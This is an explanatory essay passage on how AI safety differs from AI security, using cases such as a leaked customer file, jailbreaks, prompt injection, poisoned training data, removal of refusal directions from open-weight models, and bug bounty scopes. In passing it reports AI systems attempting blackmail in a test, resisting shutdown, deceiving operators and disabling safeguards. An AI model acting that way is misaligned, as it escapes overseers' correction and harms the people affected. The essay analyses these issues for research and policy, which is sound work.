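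Applied to AI, the safety side includes self-driving cars that hit pedestrians, chatbots that produce toxic or misleading text, and AI systems that escape human control. On the security side, Qi and colleagues list things to protect, including training data, which attackers can poison with false examples or extract from a finished model. They also list system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, because they may contain trade secrets or private data. The list also includes a model's availability, which attackers can disrupt by flooding the model with requests or sending it "sponge examples", inputs designed to use up as much time and energy as possible.

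A security team can work through such a list without guessing anyone's motives, which is an advantage over the intent rule. Investigators can often establish that someone altered a file well before they know who did it or why.

The protection rule also works well for two-stage incidents. If a hacker takes over a self-driving car and crashes it, the takeover is a security failure and the crash is a safety failure. The crash doesn't fit the intent rule well, because the hacker meant it to happen. Lin and colleagues still call it a safety failure, which is consistent with the protection rule. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* likewise treats prompt injection as a security failure that leads to unsafe actions, and adds that honest errors can cause safety harms without any security failure.

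Safety measures can create security problems too. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* gives the examples of remote diagnostic connections, emergency maintenance passwords and over-the-air update channels. Engineers add these to repair systems quickly, but each gives attackers another way in.

Qi and colleagues' wording depends on intent as well as direction, because it includes the word "malicious". Taken literally, that word would exclude a curious customer who breaks something for fun, and "external" would exclude a dishonest employee. The rule is easier to test if it drops both words and depends only on direction.

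### One leaked file, six explanations

A company's AI agent, which handles email from customers, sends a confidential customer file to an outsider. The table gives six possible explanations. In the second, the employee has permission to use the agent and doesn't have to trick it. In the last, a customer who is bypassing the agent's safeguards for fun unexpectedly receives someone else's file. The final column uses the UK government's 2023 definitions, under which safety covers deliberate and accidental harm from AI, and security covers malicious attacks on AI systems and related assets.

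| Explanation | Intent rule | Protection rule | UK definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misread an instruction | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| An employee told it to send the file, for fraud | Security | Safety, unless the file counts as part of the system | Safety; also security if the order counts as an attack |
| An incoming email held hidden instructions | Security | Security, followed by harm to the customer (safety) | Both |
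| An attacker had poisoned its training data | Security | Security, followed by harm to the customer (safety) | Both |
| The agent was pursuing a goal of its own | Safety, unless the agent itself counts as an adversary | Safety; also security if the agent broke a safeguard | Safety |
| A customer was playing with it | Safety, because nobody meant any harm | Security, because the customer broke a safeguard | Safety |

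The rules agree about hidden instructions and poisoned data because in both cases a malicious person interferes with the system. Qi and colleagues describe a real vulnerability much like the one in the table. In 2024 a researcher showed that hidden instructions could make Amazon's Q, an assistant for businesses, produce a malicious link. If the user clicked it, the link would send the user's chat history to the attacker. Poisoning happens earlier, during training, but it also requires someone to tamper with the system. (If the errors had got into the training data by accident, both rules would make the leak a safety problem.)

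The two rules can give different answers when malice and interference don't occur together. The fraudulent employee is malicious but uses the agent in the normal way. Lin and colleagues include "malicious insiders" among their adversaries, so this case falls under security by the intent rule. Under the protection rule, the answer depends on what counts as the system. If the system is only the agent, nobody has harmed it, but it has harmed a customer. If the system includes the company's files, the employee has breached their confidentiality, which is an ordinary security incident. Most security departments would take the second view, but the rule doesn't require it.

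Cisco includes protection from "unauthorized use" in its definition of AI security, but that leaves open what counts as unauthorized. If an employee who is allowed to use a company's AI agent uses it for fraud, whether that use was authorised depends on whether the company gave permission for any use by that person or only for certain purposes.

The playful customer interferes with the agent but has no malice. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that such users are a grey area and mention Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and that, according to Lin's talk, turned offensive within 16 hours. People who provoke a chatbot out of curiosity or for amusement can still cause harm. Safety engineers have a category that partly fits this behaviour. *The Conscience Fallacy* notes that the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 expects designers to anticipate "reasonably foreseeable misuse" arising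 from predictable human behaviour. Developers can predict that people will try to make a public chatbot say something rude, which is a good reason to plan for the customer as a safety matter, although they may need a security specialist to repair the safeguard.

The 2023 UK definitions put all six cases under safety and some of them under security as well. They suit an institute that wants permission to study the whole range of problems, but they can't sort incidents into two separate groups.

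The table also depends on counting a leak as a safety problem. *The Opportunity to Regulate Cybersecurity in the EU (and the World)* (2022) defines safety as freedom from accidents or losses, yet concludes that someone obtaining personal information involves no "direct safety element", whether or not there was an attack. On that view, even the leak caused by the misread instruction was not a safety failure. The definition by Lin and colleagues includes the leak, because it covers harmful outcomes to individuals and institutions without requiring injury or property damage.

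### Misuse without an attack

The employee at least took something that belonged to the company. Many people who misuse an AI system take nothing from it. Suppose a fraudster downloads a model that anyone may use, asks it for a thousand scam emails and gets them. The fraudster means to harm people but hasn't stolen, altered or tricked anything, and the model worked as its developer built it to.

This is clearly a safety problem under the protection rule, because the harm goes from the system to the world. The idea behind the intent rule suggests security, because the harm is deliberate, but the case fits neither of the definitions that Lin and colleagues give. Their definition of safety requires the harm to be unintended, and their definition of security requires an attack on the model's data, algorithms or operations, which didn't happen here.

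They do discuss misuse, and divide it by intent. Their safety example is a person who relies on false medical advice from a chatbot. Their security example is an attacker who uses prompt injection to get past a model's filters and make it write malicious code. Neither example matches the fraudster, because the person with the medical question means no harm (and most people wouldn't call relying on false advice misuse), while the attacker has to get past the model's filters.

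The same difficulty appears in the paper's table of cases, which sorts problems in three industries into safety and security. The rows on healthcare and cars are clear enough. A hospital's safety problems include diagnostic errors in rare diseases, and its security problems include tampering with medical devices. A car's safety problems include unusual road situations, and its security problems include false signals sent to its sensors. The row on chatbots is less clear. It puts avoiding "inherently harmful instructions" under safety and preventing "intentional misuse" to generate malicious code under security, but a model that refuses a plain request for malicious software seems to be doing both.

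One could fix the intent rule by no longer requiring an attack, so that security would cover any deliberate harm done with AI. That would close the gap, but it would also make security specialists responsible for scams, propaganda and chemical weapons, where knowledge of fraud or chemistry can matter more than knowledge of computer security. Confidentiality, integrity and availability would no longer describe what they protect, because using a model for fraud leaves all three intact in the model.

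Qi and colleagues offer a better solution by dividing the work of preventing misuse instead of classifying misuse itself. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is safety work, because it prevents the model from harming people. Keeping users from getting around the refusals is security work, because it protects the integrity of a safeguard. Both are necessary, since a determined criminal won't give up after a plain request is refused.

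This affects red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave before criminals do. Qi and colleagues found that early red-teaming of language models seldom considered the attacks that security researchers commonly study. They ask testers to state their threat model, meaning who might attack, what the attackers want and what they can do. Otherwise, people may mistake a model's refusal of polite requests for resistance to attack.

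This division of work doesn't help much with the fraudster's model, however. If the model has no safeguards, there are none to protect from being bypassed, and only the safety problem remains.

### A jailbreak that does little harm

Jailbreaks look easier to classify, because a jailbreaker does have to get past safeguards. Lin and colleagues treat them as a security problem, and so do Qi and colleagues, who consider a jailbreak a failure of integrity. In *For Policy's Sake*, a lawyer who works on AI governance for a large European company uses a version of the protection rule and also puts jailbreaks under security.

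In 2024, Qi and colleagues described a debate over whether jailbreaks were worth worrying about. Critics, who often used the example of asking a model how to build a bomb, argued that jailbroken models gave answers that were inappropriate but too naive and impractical to make anyone more dangerous. They therefore saw no real safety hazard.

Qi and colleagues accepted that the models of the time posed moderate hazards. They replied that a safeguard is a critical part of the system, so a safeguard that an attacker can break is a security failure in itself. They argued that researchers can study attacks and defences as a "self-contained security game" without first showing that each successful attack would hurt someone. They thought this would prepare developers for more powerful models, whose answers might be much more dangerous.

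People judge locks this way. A lock that opens with a paper clip is a bad lock even if the cupboard is empty, and the owner would want to know before putting anything valuable inside. The argument is therefore a good reason to research jailbreaks early, but a weaker reason to treat every jailbreak as a serious incident, because nobody loses anything when an empty cupboard is opened. Safeguards matter because of the harm they prevent, so a company deciding what to fix first still has to ask how bad that harm would be.

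Counting safeguards as part of the system also means that, under the protection rule, the number of security failures depends partly on how many safeguards the developer has built. While the fraudster's model had no safeguards, the scam emails were only a safety problem. If the developer trains the next version to refuse such requests, and the fraudster rewords them until the model complies, the same emails reach the same victims but a security failure has occurred as well. This is odd but defensible, since climbing a fence to get into a field may count as breaking in even though walking across an open field doesn't. However, a developer with strict safeguards could report more security failures than a developer with none, even if its models do less harm.

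*The Conscience Fallacy* usefully treats security as enforcing the owner's policy. If the owner forbids a chatbot to swear and a user makes it swear, the user has clearly broken the policy, though society may not care. The paper contrasts this with safety, which people judge by how much risk society will tolerate, but it doesn't claim the contrast is a fixed boundary between the two fields.

### A model that acts like an adversary

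Misalignment is harder for both rules to classify. In his talk, Lin summarised the two kinds of failure as "The AI didn't mean to fail" and "Someone made the AI fail". He also listed a 2025 incident in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in a test. Neither summary fits this well, because no attacker made the model fail and blackmail is hard to call an accident.

Most published definitions put a misaligned model's behaviour under safety. Lin and colleagues list misaligned objectives there, as well as risks to human survival from advanced AI. Qi and colleagues include power-seeking AI systems and an agent that learns to prevent people from shutting it down because a shutdown would keep it from finishing its task. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) defines security as protection from malicious actors "other than the model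 itself", so a misaligned model falls under safety.

*For Policy's Sake* puts deceptive behaviour by goal-directed agents under safety. It puts stopping agents from copying themselves to other computers under security, even though it describes AI security as protection from malicious humans and these agents aren't human. An agent might deceive its operator in order to copy itself, so one plan could fall under both headings.

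By its wording, the intent rule assigns this case to safety, because no person intends the harm, but the rule's purpose suggests assigning it to security. The rule is useful because adversaries adapt. Alice's checksum would have failed whatever Eve's reasons for forging the message. A misaligned model may also choose actions that get around a safeguard, without anything resembling a human motive. If it does, a low failure rate in past tests may be a poor guide to what it will do next, as it would be with a human attacker. Some AI developers plan for this by treating their own models as possible threats to the safeguards and to human control.

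The protection rule depends on direction, so it is hard to apply when the threat comes from inside the system. The agent harmed someone outside the system, the customer whose file it sent, so the case belongs to safety. But if the agent disabled a safeguard first, it also damaged the system from within. The Germanwings co-pilot was a similar inside threat, who used the cockpit door against the people it was supposed to protect. *The Conscience Fallacy* avoids this problem because it doesn't define security by direction. It counts a model's undermining of its safeguards as a security breach, wherever the threat came from, because the model has entered a state that its owner's policy forbids.

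The rule could use adaptation instead of intent. Security would then cover anything, criminal or model, that can search for weaknesses in a defence and change its behaviour to exploit them. An agent that works around its safeguards would be a security problem. A cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because nobody told it to avoid vases is also misaligned, but it would remain a safety problem. The playful customer would probably move to security as well, because they kept trying different requests until one worked.

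This version is better for engineers choosing a defence, who mostly need to know that persistent attempts can break the safeguard. It fits less well with how people assign blame, because a court would want to know whether the customer meant to steal the file.

### How much a blurred border matters

None of these rules sorts every case, and some researchers would rather not try. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviews 80 benchmarks, or standard tests, for the safety and security of AI agents. It starts with definitions much like the intent rule but doesn't use them to classify the benchmarks' requirements, concluding that putting each requirement in a single category "obscures more than it clarifies". Its example is a rule that refunds above $50 need approval. An agent could break this rule because an attacker manipulated it or because it made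 a mistake. The rule is the same in both cases, so whether to call it a safety or a security requirement depends on which risk someone has in mind.

They also found that 85 per cent of the benchmarks didn't state verifiable requirements. Most gave none, and others gave only vague goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe" without defining it. For a developer, the lack of verifiable requirements is a more urgent problem than choosing between the labels "safety" and "security".

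Hong and colleagues recommend fixed checks in the software around the model, which can block a forbidden action whatever the model outputs. They judged that such checks could enforce 74 per cent of the requirements they analysed in three benchmarks. In the leaked-file case, a check that stopped the agent from emailing customer files to outside addresses could prevent the leak under any of the six explanations, so the programmer wouldn't need to know whether the cause was a mistake, a fraud or a poisoned model.

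But someone still has to decide whether the check is good enough, and the difference between accidents and attacks matters again for that decision. An attacker looking for a way around the check might get the agent to add a new address to the approved list, or to copy the file's contents into an ordinary reply. An agent that misreads instructions would rarely do either. So the tests of a requirement often divide into safety and security, even though Hong and colleagues are right that the requirements themselves often don't.

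*For Policy's Sake* anticipates several objections to separating the terms: engineers often work on both problems at once, strict categories could discourage teams from cooperating, and another set of definitions might add to the confusion. The lawyer replies that the distinction has helped explain the issues to policy teams who have to decide who is responsible for what. That is one person's experience, but a reasonable defence. People can use the words "child" and "adult" without knowing exactly when one becomes the other. The vagueness causes trouble mainly when an institution has to draw a line, and then it can choose one that suits its purpose.

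Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet similarly defended their framework by arguing that stating the differences early in a design saves time and helps engineers cover risks more completely. Engineers can also use both ideas without separating them. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* suggests doing security threat modelling within a larger safety assessment, so that what security specialists learn about possible attacks informs the estimate of harm.

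The protection rule is a good guide for the company investigating its lost file, because staff can check the incoming email, the training data and the safeguards for signs of interference before they know anyone's motives. The intent rule, or the version based on adaptation, becomes more useful when they test a repair, because a trial on a large sample of ordinary emails can show that the agent now misreads fewer instructions, but not that it will resist the next attacker.

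## Are AI safety and AI security two research fields or one?

Much AI safety research measures average behavior, for example by testing a system on ordinary emails, while much AI security research looks for worst cases, because an attacker needs only one email that works. This difference in method is the best reason to treat safety and security as two fields, although researchers in both increasingly study the same problems.

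### Average loss and worst loss

Machine learning researchers usually score a system by its loss, a number that gets larger as the result gets worse. Safety work often tries to make the average loss as small as possible:

minimise over *θ*: E[*L*(*θ*, *x*)], where *x* comes from *D*

*θ* (theta) is everything the developer can adjust, such as the model's weights and filters. The input *x* is a single input, such as a customer's request, and *D* is the distribution of inputs, meaning how often each one occurs in normal use. *L*(*θ*, *x*) is the loss when a system with settings *θ* receives *x*. E is the expected value, which is the average over the inputs in *D*, weighted by how often each occurs.

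Security work often tries to make the largest possible loss small:

minimise over *θ*: max *L*(*θ*, *x*), where *x* belongs to *A*

*A* is the set of inputs an adversary could send, and "max" means the largest loss that any of them causes. *D* doesn't appear because it doesn't matter how rarely an ordinary customer would send the same input.

The two formulas can favour different systems. Suppose a bank has two versions of an AI assistant that makes payments. The fast version acts on every request immediately, but one oddly worded request in a million causes the bank to lose £100,000. The careful version asks an employee to confirm every payment, which costs £1 each time and prevents the loss.

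| | Cost of an ordinary request | Cost of the odd request | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast version | £0 | £100,000 | £0.10 | £100,000 |
| Careful version | £1 | £1 | £1 | £1 |

The fast version loses 90p less per request on average than the careful version, but its worst loss is higher. It saves the bank money if no customer is hostile, but if an attacker learns the odd wording, a single message costs the bank as much as 100,000 confirmations.

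Qi and colleagues make the same point about a fault that ordinary queries trigger one time in a million. Ten million ordinary queries would trigger it about ten times, but an attacker who knows the right input can trigger it every time. Random testing is also a poor way to find it. A tester who tries 10,000 ordinary queries has about a 1% chance of seeing the fault, and needs about three million for a 95% chance.

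An attacker who doesn't know which input will get past a safeguard can keep trying. If the safeguard stops 99% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance that it stops 300 in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The attacker therefore has about a 95% chance of getting through within 300 tries, and about an even chance within 69. If the safeguard stops 99.9% of attempts, the attacker needs about ten times as many tries for the same chance of success, but 3,000 tries may be little trouble for someone with a computer program to send them.

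Real attempts are rarely independent. Attackers learn from refusals and improve their later attempts. But a safeguard that recognises a dangerous topic in any wording may stop all 300 attempts for the same reason. The developer can also limit the number of tries. If it closes an account after ten blocked attempts, the attacker's chance of success with that account falls to about 10%, even though the safeguard is unchanged. A test of the model alone would not measure the effect of that rule.

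Recent tests show that AI models behave less safely under attack than in ordinary use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, reports that several leading models earned ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" in standard use on the safety benchmark AILuminate, but every model tested did worse when testers tried to jailbreak it. Stamos (2026), in *AI Safety Part I*, a lecture for Stanford students, cites a 2025 study in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind adapted their attacks to 12 published jailbreak defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

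The two methods also lead to different ideas of success. Qi and colleagues observe that security researchers often lose confidence in a defence once a single adaptive attack defeats it, even if the defence still prevents many accidents.

Developers use the average formula when they train a model to refuse harmful requests. They collect many such requests and adjust the model to make it less likely to answer them. Adversarial training uses both formulas. Researchers look for the worst case for each training example, meaning the small change that does the most damage, and then train the model on the average over all the changed examples.

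The formulas are also more similar than they look. If an adversary could choose *D*, they would make every input the most harmful one, so the average loss would equal the worst loss. A researcher can therefore often decide which formula to use by asking who chooses the inputs.

Not all safety engineers think in terms of averages. Heidy Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in March 2023, warns against borrowing methods from hardware safety. Engineers can measure how often a valve or a circuit fails at random, but software faults are systematic, meaning each has a definite cause and remains until someone changes the design. Khlaaf adds that the design of a machine learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns, so careful design gives less assurance than in ordinary software.

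### How the fields grew apart

American research funders have separated the two fields. The US National Science Foundation's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme (2023) excluded work on adversaries but allowed proposals on rare events, unfamiliar conditions or human error. It offered $20 million over two years, in partnership with two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures.

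DARPA was already funding research on adversaries through Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, or GARD. The programme's announcement, *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), used as its main example a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car's software read it as a 45 mph speed limit. Existing defences stopped the attacks they were built for but failed against others, so DARPA wanted defences that worked against broad categories of attack.

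According to DARPA's *GARD* page, researchers at IBM, MITRE, Google Research and elsewhere produced public tools for testing such defences. One tool, Armory, lets researchers compare defences by running the same attacks repeatedly against each. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that by March 2024 DARPA had passed defensive technology from the programme to the Pentagon's AI office.

The two fields were easier to tell apart by their funding than by their vocabulary. DARPA funded the security research but described its purpose partly as safety. It called the deception of machine learning systems an "acute safety challenge", and Hava Siegelmann, who managed the programme, said such systems had to be "safe and incapable of being deceived".

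Excluding a topic from a call for proposals is also limited evidence of what a funder believes. A programme with $20 million may leave out attacks because another agency covers them. The National Science Foundation has also funded security, through a separate *EAGER* grant of $250,000 for a National Academies workshop on the "emerging discipline of AI security". The split did not necessarily keep researchers apart either. Bo Li, who wrote the 2024 paper with Qi, acknowledges in it support from both GARD and the foundation.

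Qi and colleagues found another sign of separation in the 2023 paper that introduced Llama 2, Meta's family of language models. A search of the paper gave 299 matches for "safety" and five for "security", and none of the five concerned attacks on AI. They argue that technical reports from several leading developers at the time gave too little attention to security and seldom discussed systematically how attackers could exploit a model.

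The count shows which word Meta preferred in one paper. It doesn't measure how thoroughly Meta tested Llama 2 against attackers, because a company that considers jailbreaks a safety problem will describe its work on them under "safety". Companies still commonly did this in 2026. In the lecture, Stamos includes red-teaming, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring for suspicious use in the large developers' "safety pipeline", though a security specialist would recognise much of this as security work.

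### Do researchers still work apart?

Newer studies of the literature suggest that research on attacks has moved into AI safety. *Whose Safety?* (2026) groups safety papers by subject and compares 2020 with 2025. Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% of safety papers to 60%. Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and related efforts to understand models fell from 56% to 33%. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, fell from 18% to under 1%.

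The study links these changes to the spread of chatbots, which gave researchers something to attack and defend. This is plausible, since millions of people could suddenly try to jailbreak a commercial product. But the group that reached 60% includes more than security research. Robustness can mean coping with bad weather as well as with an attacker, and capability control may have nothing to do with outsiders. The percentages are also unstable for any year with fewer than 50 papers.

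An earlier review looked at which subjects appear together. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, selected 383 papers on AI safety from searches they completed in November 2023. They mapped the words that occurred together in titles and abstracts and found four clusters:

- human and social concerns, such as trust and accountability
- safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error
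- supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples
- adversarial attacks and defences

So research on attacks was part of the safety literature but had its own vocabulary. It was also a fairly small part, since adversarial attacks were the third least common of the eight kinds of risk in the review. Noise and unusual data were the most common.

For their review, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for variants of "safe", "robust" and "align", but not "secure", and dropped papers that didn't give the need for safe AI as a motive. They could therefore find security research inside the safety literature, but their review can't show how much more there is outside it.

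Co-authorship would be better evidence, because it shows who works with whom. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and found that about 83% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. Just 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two communities.

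They included the conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning among their safety and ethics venues and described AI security as a related field that adapts safety concerns to present-day systems, but they didn't measure the distance between safety and security. Their description is a little unfair to security researchers, some of whom were working on attacks before modern AI safety research took shape. Qi and colleagues cite work from 2008 on poisoning a model's training data, which appeared eight years before Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents.

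Someone could repeat the study for safety and security, but would first have to sort the papers into the two fields. Counting papers on jailbreaks as safety would put many people trained in computer security in the safety group and make the fields look close, while counting them as security might make the fields look far apart. Sorting the researchers by their training or by where they published earlier would be better, because those facts don't depend on how anyone defines a jailbreak.

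### Which field contains the other?

Researchers have taken four main positions on how the fields are related.

Some researchers treat AI security as part of AI safety. Hendrycks and colleagues included adversarial robustness and AI for cyberdefence in safety, partly because research on attacks can also help prevent accidents. In a lecture, Stamos likewise called safety "the broad umbrella" over misalignment, misuse, accidents and wider effects on society. But he also listed AI security as a separate community from those working on alignment, fairness and abuse of online platforms, with its own central question of how people can hack AI.

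Those two claims are compatible, because security can serve the aims of AI safety while remaining a separate field with its own methods. Similarly, engineers who build sewers and doctors who treat cholera both serve public health, but they have different training.

Paul Christiano, who worked on the 2016 paper about accidents, went further. *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* recounts his suggestion that every alignment problem is a security problem and vice versa. One reason was that a deployed AI system needs code, hardware and rewards that remain stable when adversaries interfere with them. That is a good reason for alignment researchers to learn from security, but his claim is too strong. If a thief copies the weights of a perfectly aligned model, its developer has a security problem that better alignment wouldn't have prevented.

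**Security contains safety.** *AI Security Has Serious Terminology Issues* (Thacker, 2023) made "AI security" the overarching term. The term covered alignment, which Thacker summed up as preventing AI "from killing us", and safety, which meant stopping AI from saying harmful things, such as how to make a bomb. Thacker proposed three more categories. Application security protects products built on a model, model security prevents theft and data poisoning, and project security covers flaws in the software that developers use to build and run AI systems.

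Thacker wanted to help people find the right course, job or online community, and didn't argue at length for putting security at the top of the scheme. The three new categories help people search because each suggests a different kind of job. But the wider scheme has no obvious place for an accident such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian in fog, which involves neither harmful language nor an AI trying to kill anyone.

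**Safety and security are distinct.** Khlaaf used a form of the protection rule, and was mainly concerned that people were using security tools to answer safety questions. Some researchers had proposed "bug bounties" to reward people for reporting harms from AI systems, and wanted to rank the reports with scoring methods from computer security. Those methods rate how serious a vulnerability is and how likely someone is to exploit it, but a chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine may have no vulnerability to rate.

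Khlaaf had a similar objection to how AI companies used the term "red-teaming". In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. In AI, the term had come to mean probing a model for harmful outputs and later updating the model. Khlaaf thought this was closer to the stress tests engineers use to find unknown ways a system can fail.

Khlaaf also separated safety from alignment, which is unusual among AI researchers. On this view, alignment means making a system do what people want, while safety also covers the harm it may cause when it does what they want. A delivery robot might follow its owner's instructions and still block the pavement for people in wheelchairs.

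Despite these distinctions, Khlaaf would include threat modelling in a larger safety assessment, because a threat is one kind of hazard. In practice, this can closely resemble treating security as part of safety, except that specialists in each field keep their own tools.

Lin and colleagues also want separate fields, and their reasons follow from the intent rule. They point out that a car can drive safely in normal conditions and still be vulnerable to hackers, while a medical system can protect its data and still give biased advice. They expect clear boundaries to help researchers choose methods, funders allocate money and governments write suitable rules.

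The science foundation's programme shows that a clear boundary can also have a drawback. A researcher whose method made a model more resistant to both random errors and deliberate attacks could apply for money to study only one of these effects. Clear boundaries make it easier for funders to exclude work that crosses them, though they don't require funders to do so.

Qi and colleagues want people who manage AI risks to include both safety and security explicitly, without insisting on a hierarchy between them or on particular definitions. Either can be neglected when it is treated as part of the other. An organisation that cares mainly about attackers may reject a simple filter that prevents accidents, while one that cares mainly about accidents may forget that anyone would try to defeat the filter.

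Their best example is watermarking, in which a developer puts a hidden signal in AI-generated text or images so that software can identify them later. This helps readers when nobody is trying to deceive them. But an attacker can remove the watermark by rewriting a passage without changing its meaning. Policymakers may design a labelling rule that works well for honest users and then expect it to stop dishonest ones too. If they named both aims, they would have to judge the watermark separately for each.

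This is the most practical of the four positions, since people can adopt it without first agreeing on what the fields are called. It doesn't settle whether there are two fields. Safety and security have different histories, funders and standards of proof, so on current evidence they are two. But the overlap between them is large and growing, and a specialist in jailbreaks could reasonably claim to belong to either.

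Some people in the industry are wary of separating the two fields too firmly. In February 2025, Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* quoted Chris Sestito, the head of the AI security company HiddenLayer, warning against simply assigning one problem to "the bias side" and another to "the content side". He said the situation could quickly get out of control. His warning makes sense for problems with several causes. If safety researchers ignore a failure because an attacker caused it, and security researchers ignore it because nobody broke into a computer, neither group will study it.

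Among technical specialists, "AI security" most commonly means protecting models from external threats. Axios also reported that experts "universally agree" on this meaning, but agreement isn't universal, since Thacker had used the term for almost everything.

### When the aims conflict

Improving security sometimes reduces safety, and improving safety sometimes reduces security. Qi and colleagues report that adversarial training can make a model better at resisting attacks but less accurate on ordinary inputs. A system that reads medical scans could therefore make more mistakes with patients while being better protected against an attack that may never come. Like the bank in the earlier example, a hospital would have to judge how likely an attack is.

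Openness can cause a sharper conflict, which a glossary in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls the "transparency-security trade-off". Publishing information lets other people check a developer's work and hold the developer to account, but it can also help people who want to cause harm. Lin and colleagues give the example of tools that explain how a model reaches its answers, which help engineers find faults but may also show attackers where the model is weak.

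Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a current example. Researchers can inspect their weights for hidden faults. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues used this access to study how language models refuse harmful requests. According to Stamos, they found that refusal depended largely on a single direction in a model's internal activity, a pattern that separated its responses to harmful requests from those to harmless ones.

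This was useful to safety researchers because it showed how a common safeguard worked, but it also showed how to remove it. Anyone with a copy of the weights can delete that direction, and the model will keep its knowledge but lose its ability to refuse. Stamos told students in 2026 that this takes minutes on an ordinary graphics card, and that more than 5,200 models on the sharing site Hugging Face were labelled "abliterated", the usual term for models altered this way.

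That number is a count of labels and doesn't show how many people used the models or what they did with them. Still, the developer of an open-weight model can't repair copies already downloaded. The developer of a closed model can fix a jailbreak for all its users at once, but outsiders can't verify much of what it says about the model.

How to weigh these risks depends on what a model can do. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, recommended against restricting open weights for models as capable as those of the time. Stamos contrasts this with Anthropic's view that open release is irresponsible once a model could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Both could be right, since the agency was judging the models of 2024 and Anthropic's view concerns more dangerous ones.

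Companies can also use security as an excuse for secrecy. The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates how much leading developers disclose, and Stanford HAI reports that their average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. They disclosed especially little about their training data, computing resources and the effects of their models after release. Some of the withheld information might help an attacker, but much of it would mainly help a competitor or a critic.

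Outside auditors offer a partial solution. A developer could show them the full results of its jailbreak tests, including the prompts that worked, and the auditors could publish their conclusions without the prompts. The public would have to trust the auditors, who would need to be independent enough from the developer to report bad results.

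## What depends on the distinction inside companies and in regulation?

Independent researchers, like auditors, test AI products from outside the company. Many technology companies pay bug bounties to researchers who report flaws. AI developers tend to handle ordinary security flaws separately from problems with a model's behaviour, so the label on a report can affect who reads it, how much the researcher is paid and whether the public hears about it.

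### Where a jailbreak report goes

The large AI developers mostly exclude reports of chatbot jailbreaks from their security programmes, although many specialists would call a jailbreak a security failure.

Anthropic runs its public bug bounty through HackerOne, which handles vulnerability reports for many businesses. Under Anthropic's May 2026 policy, the bounty covers flaws in infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which researchers report to a separate email address.

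Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which researchers must apply to join, offers much more for some jailbreaks. A new universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that works on a wide range of questions, can earn up to $35,000. It has to get past the company's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters around the model, and extract detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. A participant who finds an ordinary technical flaw has to report it through the security channel instead.

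In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty alongside its existing security bounty, to catch harmful flaws that don't count as security vulnerabilities. Jailbreaks are out of scope in both programmes. One of OpenAI's examples is a jailbreak that only makes a model use rude language. The company may still reward a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific remedy. It also has a private programme for biological risks, and in July OpenAI (2026) doubled that programme's reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Researchers must apply to join and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

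Google asks people to report harmful content through the product's feedback tool. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that the tool records the context and the model version, which Google's AI safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model.

The three companies would therefore probably pay nothing for a jailbreak that produces scam emails, while two of them could pay tens of thousands of dollars for one that produces advice on biological weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI treat the biological jailbreak as a safety matter, so the high reward reflects how bad the harm could be, not whether the jailbreak is classified as a security issue.

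### Where a prompt injection report goes

If the researcher finds a prompt injection that makes other people's AI agents leak their private data, OpenAI accepts the report in its safety programme, provided the attack succeeds at least half the time. The programme also accepts reports of leaks of OpenAI's own confidential information, which most specialists would call a breach of system security. So "safety" here partly means whatever the security programme doesn't cover. Staff from both programmes sort the reports and may move a report from one programme to the other.

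Such a move could earn the researcher much more money. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* put the top safety reward at $7,500. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, a critical security flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. A typical report will earn much less than these maximums, but a researcher who can honestly describe a flaw as either a safety or a security problem still has a reason to call it a security vulnerability.

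News reports differ on whether Google's AI bug bounty programme covers prompt injections. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* listed them as out of scope, along with jailbreaks and alignment problems. But heise's *Google* says Google rewards prompt injections that the victim can't see and that change the victim's account. Google probably bases its rewards on an attack's effect much more than its technique, so an injection that only makes the model say something silly earns nothing.

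Anthropic's public policy doesn't mention prompt injection. It covers flaws in code and excludes problems with a model's responses, but a hijacked agent usually involves both, because the model follows hidden text and the surrounding software lets it act on that text.

| Company | A jailbreak | A prompt injection that leaks a victim's data |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Outside the public safety programme; up to $50,000 in a private one if universal and biological | Public safety programme, up to $7,500, unless staff move it to security |
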